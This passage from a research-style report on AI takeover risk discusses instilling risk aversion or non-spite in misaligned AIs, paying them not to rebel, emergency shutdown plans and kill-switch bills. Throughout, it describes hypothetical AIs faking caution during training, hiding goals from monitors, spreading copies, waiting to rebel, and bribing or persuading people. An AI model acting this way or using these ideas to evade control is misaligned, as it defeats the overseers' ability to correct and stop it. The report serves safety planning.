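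*But why would the AI kill us?* raises the more practical danger that people left alive are clever antagonists who could build another AI. A reply to it puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 percent, not 99. Finnveden thinks AIs could probably use surveillance to stop humans from competing with them, without using many resources or interfering much with human happiness. If so, the danger is greatest with AIs that only just manage to take over and can't yet safely leave enemies alive.

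Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreement about these numbers should change what people do, since humanity would lose most of its future even if everyone survived. Sparing people would take few resources precisely because they would be left with so little. That small share is a good reason to value survival at close to 0 for someone who measures the future by its resources, but not for someone who wants their children to live.

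### What to want from a misaligned AI

None of this shows that people can influence what happens after a takeover. Finnveden's backup plans, which Forethought updated in 2025, start with a list of desirable traits.

One is a lack of spite. Human sadism shows that a desire to harm others can arise without anyone intending it. Finnveden finds it plausible that training an AI only on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, would make spite more likely.

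Another is diminishing returns to resources, meaning each extra unit is worth less to the AI than the one before. Suppose a misaligned AI has escaped and has a 60 percent chance of winning a war against humanity. If its returns don't diminish, it won't settle for less than 60 percent of everything. If people's returns don't diminish either, they won't settle for less than 40 percent, so the only gain from a deal is avoiding the damage a war would do. If both sides instead value resources at the square root of their share, the AI would accept anything above 36 percent (0.6²) and people anything above 16 percent (0.4²). That leaves almost half of everything to divide, so both sides would prefer a wide range of deals to war.

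Both sides still have to reach a deal and keep it, so Finnveden also wants misaligned AIs to be ready to cooperate. An AI's decision theory could matter here, because under some theories an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. This can give it a reason to cooperate even with distant civilisations it will never meet, some of which might share human values. Finnveden thinks such trade is reasonably likely to lead a misaligned AI to leave humans their small utopia. The chain of reasoning is long, and relying on it would be rash.

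If trade doesn't save people, an AI with some concern for what they want, by their own standards, still could. Developers might try to train this concern directly. They could also treat AI systems well, in the hope that an AI that has learned a sense of justice would treat people well in return.

Finnveden also considers whether some AIs might deserve to inherit power. The researcher Paul Christiano has suggested simulating AI systems that have to decide whether to hand power to an alien intelligence they have built. If they hand it to an alien that has itself been similarly generous, people might have a reason to be equally generous to them. Finnveden calls the idea incredibly complicated.

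### How training might instil these traits

Finnveden proposes studying how training data, training methods and prompts shape an AI's general behaviour, and then using whatever produces the right traits. To study spite, for example, researchers could train some models only on zero-sum games and others on a mixture that includes cooperative games. They could then give both groups dilemmas with exact payoffs and change one detail at a time.

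The obvious method is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. But developers can only use examples they can set up, and the trait has to last after humans have lost control. Fine-tuning might add only a shallow habit that covers the test cases. Finnveden has somewhat more hope for traits that appear without much searching. If one way of training usually produces spiteful models and another usually doesn't, the difference probably goes deeper than a habit.

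As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions, test them all and deploy the best. Finnveden says this would always be likely to fail, partly because the models might realise what the test was for and fake the right answers.

The same research could help with alignment. If researchers found a kind of training that reliably made AIs accept correction, they would have less need for a backup plan. Finnveden thinks being able to influence several valuable traits makes the research perhaps three times as exciting, not a hundred times.

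### Surrogate goals

Someone trying to extort an AI will threaten whatever it cares about, and may carry out the threat if bargaining fails. A surrogate goal gives the extortionist something harmless to threaten instead.

An AI that looks after a town might face extortionists who threaten to poison the water. Suppose that before any threat arrives, the AI adopts a new goal of preventing anyone from smashing a certain blue vase, and it minds a smashed vase exactly as much as a poisoned reservoir. Because smashing a vase is easier than poisoning a reservoir, extortionists would threaten the vase instead. The AI would give in as often as before. If it refused 10 threats in 100 and the extortionists carried those out, the result would be 10 broken vases instead of 10 poisonings.

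The AI must actually care about the vase. If it only pretends to, it will refuse to give in to threats against the vase, and the extortionists will go back to threatening the water. It must also keep the goal when it modifies itself or designs a successor. And it must not become easier to extort, because easy threats that work would attract more extortionists.

Forethought's list proposes, as a first step, giving one of today's language models a surrogate goal and testing whether it tries to keep that goal when it designs a future system. Even a perfect surrogate goal would help only against threats. It wouldn't stop an AI from killing people as a side effect or causing suffering for its own sake.

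### Paying an AI not to rebel

Diminishing returns could also lower the payment needed to get a misaligned AI to cooperate rather than try to take over. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Developers would then pay the AIs for their work and let them spend the money more or less as they liked. This salary would give a misaligned AI more to lose by rebelling than if it got nothing for cooperating.

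Paying a risk-neutral AI would be ruinous. If it had a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stay loyal, and it would have little reason to believe them. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest aiming for an AI whose utility from wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α sets how risk-averse the AI is. The AI's utility never rises above 1, so it values the whole universe barely more than a modest fortune.

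Let s be the AI's estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed, q its estimate of the chance that people would pay as promised, and x the payment. A failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave it with nothing. It prefers payment to rebellion if

q(1 − e^(−αx)) > s

which means that x has to be more than (1/α) ln[q/(q − s)]. With wealth in dollars and α = 0.01, this gives:

| Chance of payment (q) | Chance that rebellion succeeds (s) | Payment needed |
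|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 50% | 50% | No payment is enough |
| 90% | 95% | No payment is enough |

If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, $394 is worth the same to it as about 10 cents a day. Developers wouldn't have to get the AI's level of risk aversion, α, exactly right. If the AI were a ten-thousandth as risk-averse, it would want about $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for superhuman work. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than take a 51 percent chance of $394.

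The scheme stops working when the AI thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay, so it can't restrain an AI that is almost sure of winning. Offering more doesn't help, because a bigger payment can't make up for a lower chance of getting it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker AIs will probably come first, and that people could pay those to admit to being misaligned or to do safety research. Even a very capable AI may be less sure of winning earlier in its training, when an apparent chance to escape could be a test.

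The AI also has to believe the offer. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and both developers and users often make it fake offers, so it has reason to be suspicious. A long record of small payments would help, as would public commitments that an AI could check against several sources.

Tom Davidson's *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* (2023) considers AIs that can't take over themselves but could help a later AI do it. Let C be the value of the compensation to the AI, T the value of a takeover, h the chance that humans win whatever the AI does, and d the chance that its help would tip the balance towards takeover. The AI cooperates if

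hC > d(T − C)

If a takeover is worth 100 to the AI, compensation is worth 90, h is 50 percent and d is 10 percent, the comparison is 45 against 1, so the AI cooperates. An AI with constant returns is harder to satisfy. Even if its help would matter only one time in a thousand, it would want about 0.2 percent of what a takeover would bring, and that share could be millions of galaxies. Davidson thinks such promises are worth making but guesses that they are 100 to 1,000 times less important than alignment.

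A payment that works keeps humanity in control, so in the formula it raises the chance of success but does not change the value of failure. The effect of risk aversion after a takeover is harder to predict. An AI that wanted little might leave more for people, but a risk-averse AI might also decide that people were a risk.

### What experiments have shown

Recent experiments show that training can change an AI's attitude to risk, though not always in the way researchers want. Thornley and MacAskill report in *Risk-Averse AIs* that Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) needed only 32 examples to train the language model GPT-4o to choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as cautious. They also cite their own group's experiments (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which models that learned caution at low stakes kept much, but not all, of it when the stakes became astronomical.

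In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a character to a model instead of showing it correct answers. They wrote short lists of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave them to one copy of the model. They then trained a second copy, which couldn't see the statements, to respond as the first would. The training used open-ended situations and left out the multiple-choice gambles from the main test.

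Learning a character helped most when the researchers changed the test, for example by placing the choice within a larger piece of work or writing "likely" instead of a number. At their best, the two Qwen models that learned a character chose the right option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for Qwen models trained on the original test. But for the two Gemma models, training on the test worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on every question where the right choice was close.

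As a side effect, character training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. That might make an AI less interested in a slow plot to take over. It would also make a promise of payment in five years less attractive. Thornley and MacAskill rely on such promises for work that people can't yet evaluate, including alignment research.

These choices were hypothetical, and the models were fairly small and could not actually have seized power. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk attitudes of larger models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent of a gamble's average value for certainty at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 percent at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10 percent to 24 percent. Two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

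The rise in risk aversion is in the right direction, but the level is still far too low for cheap deals. An AI that gives up 15 percent of expected value would trade an even chance of $10 million or nothing for $4.25 million. Thornley and MacAskill's example AI, with α at 0.01, would trade it for about $69, and even their version that wants $1,000 a day would take about $693,000. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* doesn't establish whether frontier models are copying human caution from their training data or learned it from safety training, so it is unknown whether the trend would continue up to the stakes of a takeover.

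Other experiments show that training can accidentally affect behaviour far outside the task. When Betley and colleagues trained AIs to write insecure code, the AIs also began to give malicious advice and express a wish for the destruction of civilisation. One explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing, and training selects among them. If so, training on insecure code selects a villain, and training on caution about money might select someone easily satisfied, or someone timid and full of regret. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends finding out which before relying on that caution.

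### If alignment fails, would this training work?

Critics can object that anyone able to give an AI a chosen trait could simply align it. A weaker objection is that a backup trait matters only if alignment has failed, and that failure would be evidence that developers had little control over what their systems learned.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 percent chance that developers have good control over what an AI learns. If they do, alignment and the backup trait each have a 90 percent chance of taking hold. If they don't, alignment has a 10 percent chance and the trait has a 20 percent chance. Overall, the trait takes hold 62 percent of the time. When alignment fails, it takes hold only 30 percent of the time, because developers have poor control in most of those cases. A planner who used the 62 percent figure would overrate the backup plan by about a factor of two.

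The trait still appears in almost a third of the failures, because it is easier to instill than alignment. Thornley and MacAskill note that an AI can have almost any goal and still be risk-averse. Even an AI that wants only paperclips could prefer a safe salary to a gamble on controlling the universe. Developers can also check a choice between two gambles with simple arithmetic, whereas checking whether an AI has followed instructions across millions of lines of code is very hard. Finnveden adds that a willingness to accept correction might be unusually difficult to train, for reasons that don't apply to spite.

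The objection is much stronger against giving an AI a rich concern for people. Finnveden doubts that developers could give an AI a large share of human values without also being able to make it safe. A little respect for what existing people want might be simpler, but Greenblatt's commenter gives that trait a low chance.

### Situations nobody can test

A trait that takes hold in training may not last. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. Success would be encouraging, but $100,000 is still far less than control of the world, and nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over.

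A risk-averse AI might also start taking risks if it expected to face many similar choices, or knew that many copies of itself would face them. Many risk-averse agents would accept a gamble if they could repeat it often enough, since gains and losses tend to average out. But an agent with the utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend would reject any number of independent repetitions of a gamble that it would reject once. It would also be equally cautious whether rich or poor, so its salary wouldn't gradually make it bolder. Real AIs would only approximate this function, however, and might not have all its advantages.

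Faking is harder to rule out. An AI that already wanted the universe, and understood that it was in training, could pretend to be cautious until it was free. It would pass the $100,000 test as easily as the $1,000 one. Thornley and MacAskill hope to train an AI to be cautious before it understands its situation well enough to pretend, and the 32 examples suggest that this could be quick. But how quickly an AI learns to choose the safe option in a quiz is weak evidence of how quickly it could learn to want little.

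### Near misses

Trying to make an AI care about people could also make failure worse. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare might create vast numbers of people, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do. Greenblatt's commenter imagines an AI surrounding itself with crude simulated humans who say "amazing work" around the clock. This would only be a waste if the simulations feel nothing, but it could be far worse than extinction if they suffer.

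Greenblatt agrees that goals left over from training could make the future somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than a future designed to produce suffering. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would be unlikely to keep such a specific interest in people. That would make near misses rarer, but the same reflection might also lead the AI to drop its kindness to people.

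If indifference is worth 0, real concern 10 and a near miss −50, trying to instil concern is worthwhile only if it is more than five times as likely to produce real concern as a near miss. Nobody can promise those odds for an AI they have failed to align. Trying to remove spite is safer, because an attempt that falls short usually leaves the AI no worse than before.

Risk aversion is safer on its own than combined with concern for people. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that cares only about human welfare and is very risk-averse about it. Such an AI might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a hellish future. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare, and to pair it with respect for rules, laws and instructions. An AI that learned risk aversion and concern for people but not this respect would be dangerous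 in this way.

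## Stopping a failure before it becomes permanent

An AI's attitude to risk or to people matters most once nobody can stop it. Before that point, operators may still be able to shut a misaligned system down or cut it off from the computers it needs. An emergency plan for doing so could help even if nobody ever used it. It would make a rebellion less likely to succeed, so the payments described above could be smaller and still persuade an AI to cooperate.

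### Three layers of defence

Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, each meant to work when another fails. A nuclear plant has reliable equipment, instruments that detect faults, and an emergency plan in case neither is enough. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers:

- Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start.
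- Response makes a catastrophe less likely to become global.
- Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover.

Response is what this report calls stopping a failure in progress, and resilience is mostly recovery.

A danger has to get past all three layers to cause extinction. Let c be the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. The risk of extinction is

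c × g × e

As an invented example, suppose prevention fails with probability 0.2, response with probability 0.5 and resilience with probability 0.9. The risk is then 9 percent. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk to 4.5 percent. Lowering just one by 10 percentage points reduces the risk to 4.5 percent for prevention, 7.2 percent for response or 8 percent for resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve most often with the money they have.

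A probability close to 100 percent is usually hard to halve. Halving a 90 percent chance that humanity does not survive would mean raising its chance of survival from 10 percent to 55 percent. The response layer can do almost nothing about a large asteroid, because the damage is global from the start, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. A hostile AI may call for more emphasis on prevention and response, because survivors would have little hope of defeating it once it had won.

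The size of the budget matters too. Suppose the first halving in each layer costs $1 billion, and each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. With $3 billion, a planner could halve one layer's number twice, which lowers the risk from 9 percent to about 2.3 percent, or halve all three once, which lowers it to about 1.1 percent. With $1 billion, the planner could halve the number in only one layer.

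This model fits sudden disasters better than gradual ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden disaster, by handing more and more decisions to AI systems until there was no realistic way to take them back. People might have years to respond, but no obvious moment to start.

### When layers fail together

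The formula works only if g is the chance that response fails *against a danger that has already got past prevention*. A company that estimated g from how often its staff contain ordinary software faults would probably get too low a figure, because an AI that has fooled its evaluators is harder to handle.

Suppose two layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of the time. Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables both. That cause occurs 5 percent of the time. In the other 95 percent of cases, each layer has to fail about 5.26 percent of the time to bring its total to 10 percent. The chance that both fail is then

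0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 5.3 percent

Adding more layers with the same weakness barely helps:

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if half of each layer's failures share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third layer that failed 30 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower the 5.3 percent to 1.6 percent. Although it would fail three times as often as each of the other layers, it would be far more useful than another layer like them.

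The deadliest accident in aviation history shows how one event can remove a protection somewhere else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recount that a terrorist attack at one airport sent extra planes to another. Congestion there stopped planes from using separate routes for taxiing and taking off, and two collided on the runway.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for weaknesses shared by seven ways of aligning AI. They considered seven conditions under which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI that learns early in training to fake good behaviour.

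Three of the methods are cheap and easy to add to the way companies already train AI. One rewards a model for answers that people prefer, another uses an AI judge that follows written principles, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions: capability jumps, early deception, bad behaviour that spreads from one narrow task to many others, tasks that are as hard to judge as to do, and training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways. A company that used all three methods might therefore overestimate its protection, which would be little better than one method provides.

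Two of the other methods, AI debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, only dangerous behaviour in new situations clearly threatens both methods. But nobody has shown that debate can be built into a leading general-purpose system.

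Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains at least one inconsistency. In their table, they list a method called iterated amplification as having no problems with deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also judge only whether a method could fail under some condition, not how often it would, so their results can't provide the percentages for a calculation like the one above.

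They leave out monitoring and emergency measures, which they consider promising because these measures work so differently. A shutdown, for example, can work even if no one is able to judge an AI's answers. But someone has to notice that something is wrong, and an AI that can hide its goals during training can probably hide them from monitors as well. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same organisations and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. A government too divided to regulate AI companies may also be too divided to order a shutdown.

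Michael Dickens makes a related complaint about company plans in *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*. He considers Google's April 2025 plan the best he knows of from a leading AI company, but lists eight conditions it depends on. For example, Google must recognise which capabilities are dangerous and have enough time to add protections once they appear. If the conditions were independent and each was 90 percent likely, the chance that all eight held would be 43 percent.

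Google's plan has some fallback, since it first tries to give the model good goals and then to limit the harm if that fails. Dickens wants companies to have a fallback for every step of their main plan and to publish it. He also wants governments to require plans for a list of possible futures, including both fast and slow progress in AI. He wrote most of the essay a year before publishing it in June 2026, and says he isn't sure what the companies' plans look like now.

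### Four emergency plans

Several researchers have written plans for the response layer. RAND, an American research institute, published two of them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers what companies and governments should have ready. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone. The playbook by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is mostly about limiting what an AI system can do before anything goes wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches responses to the severity of an incident.

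| Plan | Trigger | Who acts | What they do | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | The decision to deploy an AI system, above all in a high-stakes setting | Policymakers and whoever deploys the system | Restrict its tools and permissions, and keep emergency plans ready | An AI that persuades people to give it more access |
| Somani and colleagues | Not yet agreed | AI developers, with governments | Report, escalate and contain quickly | An AI that gains significant resources before anyone detects it |
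| Gruetzemacher | Damage about as great as the response would cause | Developers, then national authorities, then top political leaders | Isolate one system, then restrict networks and computing, then cut power | An AI that no longer depends on infrastructure people control |
| Vermeer | A rogue AI that is spreading worldwide and poses a likely, imminent catastrophe | The US government | Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown or specialised AI | An AI that survives in protected machines or returns from backups |

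The playbook lists three questions about each system: what people will use it for and where, what tools it has, and what it may do with them without asking first. An AI that schedules hospital staff doesn't need to send money, so it shouldn't be able to. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to work against such limits. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because a well-aligned system could still malfunction.

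They propose living with this vulnerability indefinitely and preventing anything from setting it off. That would be difficult with any set of precautions. Even a 1 percent annual chance of failure would compound to about 63 percent over a century.

Gruetzemacher divides incidents into three classes. In Class 0, people deal with the problem within a single data centre or on a smaller scale, perhaps by isolating one system. Class 1 involves restricting important infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network. Class 2 involves an emergency shutdown of power or production, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

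The right response also depends on whether an AI is working against its operators. If many AI systems are reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, disconnecting them may be enough. Stock exchanges halt trading in a crash for the same reason. Engineers can build these automatic circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, and Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect the system by default if the breaker stops working. If an AI is actively resisting its operators, the measures need to become steadily more severe and stay in place until people have confirmed that the danger is over.

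Confirming that no working copy of the AI remains may be the hardest part. A copy could survive even if it can no longer act, and if people then restore the networks, they face the same problem again. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI is gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

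The last resorts that Vermeer examines look worse in detail. A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. But the strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to about a tenth, and large data centres may be just as well protected. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people need it at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

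An internet shutdown would be less destructive but difficult to carry out, because the internet has many alternative routes. Gruetzemacher replies that even a partial shutdown would disrupt an AI's activities, but concedes that the AI would probably keep spreading. The third option is to use specialised AI systems to hunt down the rogue one or compete with it for computing power. These systems don't exist yet, and Vermeer warns that people might lose control of them too.

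Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a situation is therefore critical. This is good evidence against relying on a last-minute rescue. It is much weaker evidence about earlier responses, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

### Deciding when to act

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should count as an emergency, but governments have started to treat the possibility as real. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, though the listing alone doesn't establish when officials should shut down an AI system.

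Gruetzemacher suggests using a measure once the incident is doing about as much damage as the measure would. This rule is sensible when people know what is happening. In an emergency they might not, so they also have to consider how likely the alarm is to be genuine.

Let H be the harm if nobody responds to a real emergency, D the harm that the response itself causes, w the chance that the response works, and a the chance that the alarm is real. Responding is better than doing nothing if

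a × w × H > D

Suppose permanent loss of control would do 100 units of harm and each response has a 50 percent chance of preventing it. The alarm then has to be this likely to be real:

| Response | Harm it causes | Minimum chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down one data centre | 0.01 | 0.02% |
| Cut off a country's networks | 2 | 4% |
| Cut power worldwide | 20 | 40% |

Most alarms would probably be false even with a good detector. If an emergency happens in one month out of 1,000, and the detector catches 99 percent of emergencies but goes off in 1 percent of ordinary months, only about 9 percent of its alarms are real. With these numbers, an alarm would justify shutting down the data centre or cutting off the networks but not cutting power worldwide.

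The less disruptive measures also give responders time to learn more while keeping drastic action available, provided the AI can't spread in the meantime. Nobody should cut the world's power on a 9 percent chance if an hour of checking could settle the question. Gruetzemacher requires very strong evidence before anything so drastic, but leaves detection to others. The plan is incomplete without a detection method, since every step depends on knowing which class of incident has begun.

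Preparing society for a shutdown also lowers the minimum chance needed to justify one. If stores of food and backup power reduced the harm of a worldwide power cut from 20 to 4, that minimum would fall from 40 percent to 8 percent. Gruetzemacher argues, without using these numbers, that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that people will survive it. Researchers have studied how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe, but he says no government has acted on their work.

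Leaders can also practise for an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior US officials and had to recommend a response. Without practice, a committee might spend the first hours of an emergency working out who has the authority to decide.

### Shutdown bills in the United States

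In 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had acted on their own, members of Congress proposed several laws on shutting AI down, which ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* summarises:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from late July, would make developers slow, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. It has support from both parties.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. It also has support from both parties.
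- The AI Emergency Button Act came from the Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr on 24 September.

On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill also called the AI Emergency Button Act. None of the bills had become law when ITPro wrote about them, and ITPro expected that months might pass before the president signed one.

The first bill appeared within weeks of the companies' statements, which is quick for Congress. But even a quick law takes months, so legislators can only prepare for emergencies. Companies and agencies have to respond to them with whatever powers they already have.

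A legal duty to build a shutdown mechanism would help most with systems that the developer runs on its own computers or on ones rented from a cloud provider. It would do little about copies elsewhere. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is now on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Wilson is right about AI in general, but stopping one dangerous model doesn't require shutting down every AI. If that model can run only in a few large data centres, a mechanism that covers those could be enough.

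Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, worries about the disruption if a model that businesses rely on disappears overnight. Smaller companies are especially exposed because many of them depend on the same few models. The article recommends listing every process that uses AI, preparing a fallback for the important ones and avoiding reliance on a single provider. These steps are meant to protect businesses, but they would also lower D in the formula above, so a regulator could justify acting on weaker evidence.

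Few organisations seem ready. Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, up from the 60 percent it had forecast. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But even half the 79 percent would be worrying, because stopping a single agent is the easiest case in any of these plans.

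### Whether there would be time

Critics of emergency planning argue that an AI capable of taking over would do so before anyone could react. They say it would know about the plans and act only once the plans couldn't stop it. Gruetzemacher thinks this belief is why there is so little work on response.

An escaped system could spread faster than people can respond. If its copies doubled every six hours, there would be 16 after one day, 256 after two, and more than 250 million after a week. Responding a day earlier would mean dealing with a sixteenth as many copies. A committee that needs three days to meet would be useless against such a system, but a circuit breaker that acts within seconds might help.

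Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that whether a disaster moves too fast to stop depends partly on the people responding. They recommend detecting damage early, having plans that people can carry out at once, and making sure that the disaster can't disable the plan. For example, they advise against keeping the instructions for a power cut on a computer.

The critics are probably right about the most capable systems, but an emergency plan can be worthwhile without working against those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned system has started acting against its operators:

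| Type of system | Share of cases | Chance of stopping it without a plan | Chance with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Middling | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Very capable | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The plan doesn't change the chance of stopping weak systems, which operators can usually stop anyway, or very capable ones. It raises the overall chance of stopping a failure from 59.5 to 68.5 percent, entirely because of the cases in between. This adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance of success in the earlier formula, given a 40 percent chance that a dangerous misaligned system appears. If only 2 percent of cases were in the middle, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the disagreement about emergency planning is about the size of that middle group.

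A patient AI would reduce the number of failures that people could stop. If it could tell that a rebellion would fail, it would behave well and wait until it or its successors were stronger. The failures that people manage to stop would then come mainly from impatient or careless systems, so people could learn little about patient ones from a record of successful responses.

But waiting is risky for the AI too. Its developers might discover its goals, retrain it, or replace it with a system that has different goals. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI that expects to be replaced soon may take big risks. An AI that has just escaped may also depend for a short time on a few computers that people can identify. A good response plan leaves such a system to choose between acting too early and waiting too long, and either can give people another chance to stop it.

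A slow failure leaves plenty of time to respond, but it may never look like an emergency on any single day. If a country comes to depend on AI for its power grid, hospitals and banks over twenty years, switching the systems off will become harder every year as people forget how to do the work themselves. The best response is probably to decide at the start how much dependence is acceptable, and to check regularly that people can still manage without the AI.

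Stopping one system doesn't prevent somebody from building another like it. An emergency response turns a failure into a lasting success only if people use the time it gives them to find out what went wrong and fix it.

### Making hopeless cases merely costly

Gruetzemacher has a more ambitious answer to the critics. Some losses of control would be irreversible, and a response plan can't help with those. But people might be able to change which losses are irreversible by redesigning the systems an AI would need to seize.

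Robots could be built to stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from people, with the check in the hardware so that software couldn't remove it. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can override through a computer network, and restarting them could require two people on site. These measures rely on limits that apply even to a superintelligence, such as the difficulty of breaking good encryption or moving a switch without touching it, so they don't require people to outwit it.

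*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, points out that a society able to withstand an attack by a superintelligence would also be safe from a criminal, hostile state or company using an obedient one. Even freely available AI would no longer threaten human survival. Few other proposals cover so many dangers at once, so hardening is worth investigating, but its breadth is also a reason to doubt that it is as easy as it sounds.

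The list of protections may never be complete, and an AI needs only one route that the designers missed. The earlier argument about intelligent opponents applies in full here. People would also still control access, and an AI might persuade or bribe them. Gruetzemacher accepts that the examples assume today's secure systems would also be secure against a superintelligence, and that many of the measures would achieve little unless most countries adopted them.

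Gruetzemacher also says this work is politically easier than slowing AI down or solving alignment, and that it can start immediately. That seems true of a physical switch at a power station but less convincing for the whole programme, which by the same account would take significant resources and has no obvious organisation to run it. Even so, forcing an AI to rely on persuasion would make its plans less certain to succeed, which might deter it from trying.

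### What refuges could do

Refuges belong to the resilience layer, which matters after prevention and response have failed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a proposal for isolated underground shelters that would be permanently occupied and self-sufficient. These would protect against a pandemic, which people carry from place to place, and might help during a long period without harvests. Even for such disasters, some researchers think new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already give humanity some protection.

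An AI that wanted to kill everyone would be much harder to survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class it with dangers in which someone is trying to reach every survivor and can therefore anticipate how people might try to escape.

Moving somewhere remote has the same weakness. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well places would withstand nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and pandemics. No place is safe from all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, thanks to the kinds of advantages that recur in the study, such as isolation and the ability to grow enough food. It would still need to trade and cooperate with other countries. The comparison doesn't include AI takeover, and distance would give little protection from an opponent that could cross oceans.

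Refuges could still be useful in AI disasters where nobody is hunting survivors, such as a collapse that AI systems cause by accident or a pandemic that someone uses AI to create. People might also need refuges if they tried to stop an AI with a worldwide power cut or electromagnetic pulse, which could kill enormous numbers of people even if it worked.

Suppose such cases make up a fifth of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise end in extinction, and refuges would save humanity in half of them. The chance that a catastrophe gets past the resilience layer would fall from 90 percent to 81 percent, and the overall risk in the first example would fall from 9 percent to 8.1 percent. That would be a real gain, though lowering the chance that response fails from 50 percent to 45 percent would reduce the risk by the same amount.

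People in a refuge can rebuild only if the AI has stopped working or never took control. A refuge would therefore do more good if it also sheltered people who could help end the emergency, such as engineers who know how to restart a power grid without computers and officials with the authority to order it.

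## Whether planning for failure weakens the effort to succeed

Emergency plans and refuges could do harm if preparing them got in the way of preventing a failure. Critics of planning for failure raise four separate worries:

- People who have a backup plan may try less hard to make the main plan work.
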